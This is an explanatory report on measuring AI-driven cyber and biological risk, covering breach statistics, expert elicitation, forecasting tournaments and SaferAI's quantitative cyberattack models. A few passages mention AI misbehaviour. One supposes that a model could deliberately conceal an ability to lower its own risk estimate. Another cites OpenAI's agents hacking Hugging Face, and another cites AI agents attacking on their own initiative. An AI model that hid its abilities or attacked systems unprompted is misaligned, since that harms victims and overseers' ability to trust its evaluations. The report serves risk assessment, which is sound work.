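| April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 a month | Fewer than 7 | More than 7 times higher |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 | 5 times higher |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 | |

Reports surged by any of these comparisons. The harm was very unevenly spread. Six of the 2,094 incidents since April each exposed the data of more than 10 million people, so they account for at least 60 million of the 260 million total records. That total counts many people more than once and leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

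Nippon.com reports the view that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but gives no number. To work out how much of the rise is AI uplift, an analyst would first need the number of separate attacks, because an attack on one cloud provider can expose the data of many customers, each of which may have to file a report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November on a single service, KARTE, that affected about 2,200 companies. It also cites a private survey that found only 237 breaches in all of November. This is far fewer than the commission's total for half of October, so the two totals probably measure different things.

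The analyst would also need to know when the attacks took place. A company that reads about a wave of hacking may check its own records and find a summer break-in, which then appears in October's figures.

The next quantity is the number of attacks that used AI. Investigators can sometimes tell whether an attack did. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who could describe the instructions an attacker gave a model before it broke into an Argentine healthcare organisation within 90 minutes. In most cases, though, the victim sees only the break-in. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify them by their tools.

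Finally, the analyst has to estimate how many of the AI-assisted attacks would have succeeded anyway. A criminal who used AI to find an unlocked door might have found it by hand a week later. Two sets of invented assumptions show how much these unknowns matter:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in 16 days | 830 | 830 |
| Separate attacks | 400 | 700 |
| Attacks that used AI | 200 (50%) | 630 (90%) |
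| AI-assisted attacks that would have failed or never happened without AI | 100 (50%) | About 600 (95%) |

The commission's figures are compatible with both the high and the low estimate. If the high estimate is right, about 100 of the attacks would have happened without AI, which is close to the number of reports in 16 days of spring. If the low estimate is right, 300 would have happened anyway, so something other than AI, such as a newly published flaw in popular software, would have to explain most of the increase.

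Britain's NCSC provides the opposite kind of evidence in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, its 24 November post reporting the "marked rise" since September. The post attributes attacks to AI but, judging by press coverage, does not count them. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, and the attackers used software that lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The agency named Artex as the most prominent such program.

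The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But it also described the programs as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Both can be true because AI can increase risk by making attempts cheap, even if no single attempt is better than a skilled person's. A trial in which everyone gets one network and eight hours would miss most of this effect.

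The agency's evidence is also biased, toward attacks that are easy to detect. Current AI attack programs are "noisy", meaning that they leave many traces for defenders to notice. A quieter program could do as much damage and never appear in the agency's assessment.

Incident data can also arrive late. On 3 November, officials warned that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in newly discovered weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said the rise in attacks had begun in September.

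Together, the Japanese and British evidence makes it likely that AI contributed substantially to the autumn attacks. Britain's assessment describes a plausible mechanism, and Japan's figures show a surge at about the same time. But an analyst who entered a sevenfold uplift into a risk model would be assuming that every additional report reflected an additional attack, and that AI caused all of those attacks.

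### The baseline without AI is disappearing

Criminals could already use capable AI models in the spring of 2026, so a comparison between spring and autumn shows, at best, the effect of more or better AI. A 2021 baseline would be less affected by AI but harder to compare in other ways, because companies now use different software and defences and criminals have different targets.

Trials also have trouble measuring how people perform without AI. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. AI use was widespread among the 167 people with penetration testing experience whom Yu and colleagues surveyed. A professional who has worked with AI for two years may do worse without it than a similar professional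 did in 2021, in which case a trial that takes the AI away would exaggerate the uplift. Alternatively, people may have learned skills from AI that they keep without it, which would make the uplift look too small.

Researchers can instead let the control group use an older or freely available model. For example, 5% of novices might succeed without AI, 10% with a model anyone can download, and 12% with a company's new model. The new model then adds seven percentage points over no AI, which is relevant to how much danger AI as a whole has created. It adds two points over the downloadable model, and this figure is closer to what the company's release decision would change.

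The smaller difference is also much harder to measure. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 people in each group, roughly 50 times as many as in the Boston trial.

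## How reliable are expert judgements of AI risk?

Experts are often too sure of their estimates, and nobody has shown that anyone can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Risk models still depend on expert judgement, because tests do not show how many criminals will try to use an AI model, and incident records rarely show which attacks would have failed without AI. Careful methods of questioning experts, known as expert elicitation, reduce some of the errors. They work best where analysts can eventually score the experts against the true answers.

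### The IDEA protocol

Asking one eminent specialist is a poor way to estimate a risk. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites research from many fields in which years of experience and peer recommendations did not predict how well people made estimates under uncertainty. A virologist may know a great deal about viruses and still be bad at turning that knowledge into probabilities.

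The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses a varied group instead:

1. Investigate: each person studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers. Members compare evidence and sort out any differences in how they understood the question.
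3. Estimate: each person privately gives a second set of answers. They do not have to agree.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the answers mathematically.

Before combining experts' ranges, the analyst has to convert them to the same confidence level. Suppose one expert thinks that between 100 and 500 criminal groups will attack small firms next year, with a best guess of 200 and 60% confidence in the range. Another expert gives a range with 80% confidence. A simple way to convert the first range to 80% is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 ÷ 60, which widens the range to between 67 and 600. This assumes that the distances grow in proportion to confidence, which is only roughly true.

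Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded and on how many days the water would exceed 28°C. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and scored the answers once the real figures were known. The combined group estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for the protocol, but regular monitoring of the reef gave participants past figures to start from, which AI experts often lack.

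### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten calibration questions from their field, to which the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers. For each question, the expert gives a median, a lower limit that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper limit that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, the four resulting intervals should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is well calibrated.

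Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, explain how the model scores the match:

```
I = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)
Statistical accuracy = probability that a chi-squared variable
                       (3 degrees of freedom) exceeds 2 × n × I
```

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values in each interval and *p* is the expected share. The result is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Two invented experts show how sharply it separates people:

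| | Below lower limit | Lower limit to median | Median to upper limit | Above upper limit | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well for accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model multiplies accuracy by a measure of how informative (narrow) the ranges are. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. Without a cut-off, A would still get nearly 200 times B's weight, even if B's ranges were twice as informative.

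*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts would fail the accuracy test at the 5% level. If all were well calibrated, only about one in 20 would. The usual fault was overconfidence. Nane and Cooke found that the true values clustered at the extremes of the experts' ranges, and that underconfidence was relatively rare. Cooke writes in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, that some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time.

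To check whether the better experts were just lucky, Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent skill. The real panel's average accuracy was above that of 95% of the reshuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if skill did not matter.

The accuracy of a group estimate also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533. Combining their full probability distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286, and weighting them by performance gave 230. Across all the studies, the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from combining distributions equally,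 and 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts about their uncertainty and including it in the combined estimate.

When Cooke and colleagues derived the weights from some questions and tested them on others, performance weighting had the better overall score in 42 of the 49 studies. It gave much narrower ranges but was slightly less accurate. Cooke invented the method he was evaluating, but the data are public. Adding experts does not reliably make up for a weaker panel, because experts occasionally make enormous errors. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulations to show that averages of estimates with errors like these may never converge, however many experts take part.

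An analyst of AI risk could write calibration questions about last month's data breaches or next year's test scores, but it is much less clear that someone who answers them well can also judge an event that has never happened.

### Specialists against superforecasters

Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of predicting events, typically up to two years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought them together with specialists. The 169 participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects, tried to persuade one another and could earn money for doing so.

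The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results, and Longterm Wiki lists the figures for AI. "Catastrophe" means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
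| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, and few people changed their minds. One participant later blamed the format, in which people argued in written comments rather than in conversation.

The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. The full report, as quoted in comments under the announcement, found that 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement has long treated preventing human extinction as a priority. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. People who were already worried about extinction may have been more willing to join and to stay.

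The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would exceed the gap between the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates.

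### What happened to their shorter forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
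| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four, but the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not independent tests. The specialists did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but this was right only for AI.

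Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

Accuracy on the short-term questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to believe, but it gives no reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%.

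The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a panel, LEAP, that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. *Wave 2* (2025) drew responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. In the eighth wave, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 to see how opinions had changed. Revised forecasts show that panellists respond to events, but the revisions must be compared with outcomes to tell whether they were improvements.

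### Conditional estimates of biological risk

Asking how a risk would change if AI reached a particular ability gives a more useful answer than asking for one overall probability, because it connects the risk to something testers can measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that used this approach with 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' medians were:

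| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but AI companies block attempts to get round safeguards and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The estimates suggest that specialists think safeguards could remove most of the added risk. The median risk estimate was slightly lower for AI that enables half of non-experts to make a virus than for AI that scores well on a written test, although the first should be far more alarming. The difference may be noise, but the specialists do not seem to have distinguished much between a test score and a practical ability.

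Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the specialists' estimates, taken literally, put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists later that year, the median was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two surveys included mostly different types of expert, in different proportions. Still, it suggests that experts' forecasts of how they would respond to a test result may be a poor guide to what experts believe once the result arrives.

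Parry and colleagues' respondents differed widely around the median. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. They had also predicted the results of the Boston laboratory trial. Virologists expected 40% of the group with AI to complete the core tasks, and superforecasters expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. The groups were small, but the subject experts again expected the most change.

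After learning the trial results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may reflect people moving towards the group rather than better knowledge of the risk.

### Nine experts on ransomware

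In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol to fill in a risk model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated, for example, how likely one step of an attack would be to succeed if criminals had an AI that could complete a particular hacking task. Covering ten parts of the model at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

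The researchers had no true values to compare against, so they checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert at 0.8 gives wider ranges when far from the group, while one at 0.08 is about equally certain whether or not the others agree. This tests consistency, not calibration, since a lone expert may be right and the other eight wrong.

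The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Some answers also appear to be mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the level without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

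The study weighted all nine experts equally. Many specialists failed Cooke's accuracy test, so some of the nine were probably overconfident, but readers cannot tell which ones from their answers alone.

### Language models as experts

Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their other risk models, far more than nine people had time to give. They therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

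On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human estimates and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences led to a lower estimate of total risk. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. They sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could do a harder task, even though they were told it could also do all the easier ones.

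The language model's close agreement with human experts is limited evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows whether the humans were right. The model has also learned from text written by cybersecurity specialists, which may partly explain the agreement. The five simulated experts are one model in different roles, so they may share errors. Averaging five estimates would reduce the typical error by 55% if their errors were independent, but by only 8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

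Using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is also circular. If the model underrates what systems like it can do, its risk estimate will be too low. A model that deliberately concealed an ability could also give a low estimate when the danger was high. The model's low estimates in this study are not evidence of either problem, because the human estimates may have been too high. But asking the same model again cannot rule out either problem.

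Testing forecasts on questions whose answers emerge later can avoid this circularity. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems on such questions. It cautions against relying on studies that tested models on past events, because information about the outcomes can leak into the test. Polling on AI forecasting is also disputed. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's February 2026 survey made superforecasters sound too "bullish" about AI forecasting. A model that predicted elections well would still need a separate test of its forecasts about cybercrime.

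### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three possible foundations for such an estimate and find all of them missing:

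- Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class.
- Theory. Astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. There is no accepted theory from which to calculate what advanced AI will do.
- Tested judgement. Forecasters have records on elections and wars, but not on events like this one, and skill at one may not carry over to the other.

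The tournament results support the point about tested judgement, and waiting will do little to show which group was right. Suppose an official considers two estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 equally credible: the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. If humanity reaches 2100 without such an extinction, the official should raise the probability that the superforecasters were right only from 50% to 50.7%.

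In defence of forecasting, the Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters* argues that it can help governments even if it is only somewhat more accurate than the experts they already consult. This is a good argument for questions on which someone has compared the two, but it does not apply to extinction, where nobody can make the comparison.

Officials cannot avoid judging the risk, because a government that allows a company to release a model has in effect decided that the danger is low enough. Stating a probability at least lets others see and challenge that judgement. But a number also sounds more scientific than "we don't know", and people who repeat it tend to drop the caveats.

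Expert estimates can be useful even when they disagree widely, because a decision may be the same across the whole range. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would prevent one in ten such epidemics. The middle half of estimates in Parry and colleagues' survey runs from 0.005% to 1% a year. The safeguard is worth $5 million a year at the lower end and $1 billion at the upper end. A government can therefore adopt it at a cost of $2 million a year without deciding which experts to believe. If it costs $100 million a year, the decision depends on which experts are right, and the survey cannot settle that.

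Narayanan and Kapoor's objections weaken as the event becomes more common and closer in time:

| Estimate | Past cases | Theory | Can anyone test the forecasters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches reported next year | Many | Hardly needed | Yes, within about a year |
| Extra damage from AI in ransomware attacks on small firms | Many attacks, but few with a known contribution from AI | Partial, from the steps of an attack | Partly, if investigators can identify AI's share |
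| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Very few | Partial, from biology | Barely, because one quiet year fits almost any low estimate |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | None | None accepted | No |

The argument is convincing for extinction and nearly as strong for the epidemic. It does not justify rejecting estimates about ransomware, because experts can start from real attacks and later see some of their errors. But it does apply to some inputs to those estimates, such as how many new criminals a more capable model would attract, and the nine experts disagreed most about these inputs. Until someone has scored such estimates against real attacks, they are better suited to showing which assumptions matter than to proving that a model's risk is below a legal limit.

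## How is a quantitative AI risk model built, and what have the first ones found?

A quantitative risk model splits a harmful event into parts, gives each part a number and combines the numbers into an estimate, such as the expected damage per year. In December 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers scored the companies' safety frameworks, published one of the first detailed methods for modelling AI risks this way, along with nine models of cyberattacks. In seven of the nine, the expected damage is higher when attackers use AI. The other two results are probably due in large part to how the researchers gathered their estimates. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

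### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, split each one into parameters, estimate the baseline risk, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate the uplift, and combine everything in a simulation.

To choose scenarios for the nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues described each cyberattack by its attacker, target and method. They sorted attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. This gave 560 possible combinations, too many to model in detail. They dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and favoured attacks that have often happened. They also dropped attacks in which they expected AI to make almost no difference, so the results cannot show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

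They then split each scenario into four parameters:

```
Expected yearly loss = number of attackers
                       × attempts per attacker per year
                       × probability that an attempt succeeds
                       × loss per success
```

Counting attackers and attempts separately accounts for two possible effects of AI, which may draw new people into crime and also let existing criminals work faster. SaferAI split the probability of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each estimated assuming the previous one worked.

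Sometimes an attacker has two ways to complete a step. If one works 30% of the time, the other works 20% of the time, and their outcomes are independent, an attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). An attacker who can try only one succeeds at most 30% of the time.

Splitting an attack into more steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a defender could interrupt it. However, an expert who knows how often criminals get into company networks has implicitly counted every way in, including ones an analyst would forget to list. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting when they have data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

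The baseline describes attackers who get no significant help from AI. Most of SaferAI's data came from the previous two or three years, before many criminals used AI. The data are thin, partly because companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests a specialist can spot a planted error, but it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

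### Turning test scores into uplift

The next step is to find measurements of AI ability that indicate how much a model would help an attacker. Murray and colleagues considered 24 sets of cybersecurity tests and kept two. They often rejected a set because it consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers. Cybench, one of the two they kept, has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. In the other, BountyBench, a model has to find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

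Neither test measures how well a model can deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios begin with deception. Murray and colleagues used the hacking scores anyway, assuming these scores give some indication of a model's other abilities.

Experts then link the scores to crime. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step using an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The analyst joins the answers into a curve, which gives a value for any AI with a known score. The nine human experts did this only for ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers relied on the simulated experts described in the previous section.

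The curve assumes that an AI able to solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. Real models sometimes fail an easy task and solve a harder one, so the researchers have to approximate where such a model belongs on the scale.

An invented example shows how the parameters combine. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack five firms a year, and every attack has four steps. With AI, 20 more groups join, each group makes 50% more attempts, and the chance of success at each step rises by ten percentage points.

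| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 7.5 |
| Chance of success at each step | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| Successful attacks per year | 84 | 272 |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $16.8 million | $54.4 million |

Together, these modest changes more than triple the loss. The number of attempts rises from 500 to 900, a factor of 1.8, and the chance that each one succeeds rises by the same factor, so the loss grows by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. A company that tested only whether AI improved individual attacks would have missed the increase in attempts, which contributes as much as the increase in success rate.

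The same arithmetic gives the value of a defence. Halving the success rate of any one step would halve the loss to $27.2 million, so it makes sense for firms to target the step that is cheapest to disrupt.

In the last step of SaferAI's method, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and calculates the yearly loss. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses.

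This range covers uncertainty about the average yearly loss but leaves out random variation from year to year. If 5% of the simulated results are above $100 million, the experts' estimates imply a 5% chance that the average is above $100 million. The chance of losing that much in a given year could be considerably higher, especially if a few huge attacks cause most of the damage.

### Why dependence matters

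The width of the range depends on whether the errors in the different parameters are related. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the true value of each of the four parameters is between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess. If the errors are independent, a guess that is too high will often partly cancel one that is too low. If they move together, nothing cancels. For lognormal uncertainties, which are symmetrical when measured in multiples, the calculation is:

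```
Independent:     3^√4 = 3² = 9
Moving together: 3^4       = 81
```

If the central estimate is $16.8 million, the 90% range is about $1.9 million to $151 million when the errors are independent and about $0.2 million to $1.4 billion when they move together. The best guesses and the experts' confidence in each are the same in both cases.

Dependence can also change the average. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 50 or 150, each attacker makes one attempt, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If the two are unrelated, the average is 20 successful attacks. But criminals may be drawn to attacks that work. If the higher success rate always comes with the larger number of attackers, the average is (5 + 45) ÷ 2, or 25. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit this link.

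The models do allow for some dependence. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, and the estimates for all the steps depend on the AI's test scores, so a more capable AI raises many of them together. The simulation also takes all its values from one expert at a time, which preserves the difference between experts who are pessimistic about everything and those who aren't. But it draws the errors in most of that expert's estimates separately. If the expert has underestimated AI in general, the errors will probably all be in the same direction, and the range will be too narrow.

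Adding the missing links between parameters would require many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. Experts who struggle to estimate the number of criminals are unlikely to find it easier to estimate how that number varies with the success of each step. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the extra estimates can be too uncertain to be worth including.

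If tests fail to bring out an AI's full abilities (under-elicitation), every risk model that relies on its scores would underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a more complete risk model, the probability of this error would matter more than any other parameter. A company could therefore learn more from improving its tests than from asking more experts about criminals.

### What the nine cyber models found

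SaferAI compared attackers who had no useful AI to attackers who had unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. It used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench to represent that AI.

| Attacker level (1 = hobbyist, 5 = most capable state) | Scenario | Expected yearly loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraudulent messages to businesses | Higher (largest rise of the nine) |
| 2 | Theft of company data | Higher |
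| 2 | Sale of stolen access to networks | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading of online services | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage by a state | Lower |

AI did not consistently help one level of attacker more than another. The reasons risk increased also varied. For data theft, the estimated chance of success did not improve, but the number of attacks rose enough to increase the total loss. Across the nine models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason risk changed. The simulated experts argued that criminals who attack more often are more likely to be arrested and do not always have the equipment to expand.

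Two pairs of scenarios were designed to test whether AI would let attackers move up to larger targets. The ransomware models showed no clear shift, since the number of criminals attacking large firms barely changed. In the infrastructure models, more attackers turned to large sites, but successful attacks increased less there than at small sites.

Murray and colleagues trace the apparently reassuring results for espionage and large-firm ransomware to two features of the simulated experts' answers. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is at least plausible. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up.

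The formula SaferAI used for the average of a quantity, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, shows how this happens. Suppose the baseline ransom payment is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $21 million, which gives an average of $5 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the most likely payment to $3 million, with a range from $2 million to $4 million. The average falls to $3 million even though the most likely payment rises, entirely because the new range leaves out the rare, very large payments.

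Murray and colleagues found the same problem in the data theft, stolen access and overloading scenarios, where increases in other parameters hid it. The seven increases may therefore be too small. The one scenario with human estimates also suggests this, because the human experts estimated an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

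Murray and colleagues recommend using the models for relative comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to prioritise, rather than relying on the exact numbers. But an error that can turn an increase into a decrease can also change how the scenarios rank, and it did not affect all nine equally. The models are more useful for identifying which assumptions produced a result, as with the ransom payments.

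### How far has AI moved on?

The AI that SaferAI treated as current is now more than a year old. Scores on the Cybench tasks had already been rising quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024, and by October 2025 SaferAI was using 55% as the state of the art.

The researchers also modelled an AI that could reliably solve every task in both tests, which raised the estimated risk again. For large infrastructure, the simulated experts had reasoned that the AI of October 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI with perfect scores probably could. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network cannot be converted into a Cybench or BountyBench score, but it shows that the 2025 setting poorly describes today's best models, and the setting with perfect scores is probably closer.

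SaferAI's scale also ends there, so once an AI can solve every task, the risk model gives the same estimate for it as for any more capable AI. Analysts then have to find harder tests and ask experts to estimate the uplift again. One risk model takes each human expert up to a month of part-time work, so developers might release a new AI before the experts have finished assessing the last one.

### Missing scenarios, static defenders and false precision

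The nine scenarios cover only part of the possible harm. SaferAI's models could include a "leak" term to allow for ways an attack could succeed that the analyst has not listed, much like the extra row Kaplan and Garrick proposed for unknown scenarios. The researchers set this term to zero for simplicity. They also admit that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking on its own initiative. They argue that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small share of the risk over the following 12 months.

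That may be true of the money lost, but there was an example that year, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. All nine models start with a human attacker, so none of them could have included this incident.

Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high. If a regulator's limit is $1 billion a year and a few scenarios already add up to $2 billion, the total is over the limit whatever the missing scenarios add. If they add up to only $200 million, the missing scenarios could still push the total over the limit. A company trying to show that its model is safe to release therefore needs an upper bound.

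Adding up the scenarios is not straightforward either, because it could count some attacks twice. SaferAI's model of criminals who sell access to networks includes the damage that ransomware groups do with that access, and the ransomware models may include some of the same attacks.

Two other simplifications probably make the estimates too high. The models assume that attackers can use all of an AI's abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. If firms in the invented example improved their defences enough to bring each step back to its old success rate, the 900 attempts would cause $30.2 million in damage instead of $54.4 million, and nearly two-thirds of the uplift would disappear.

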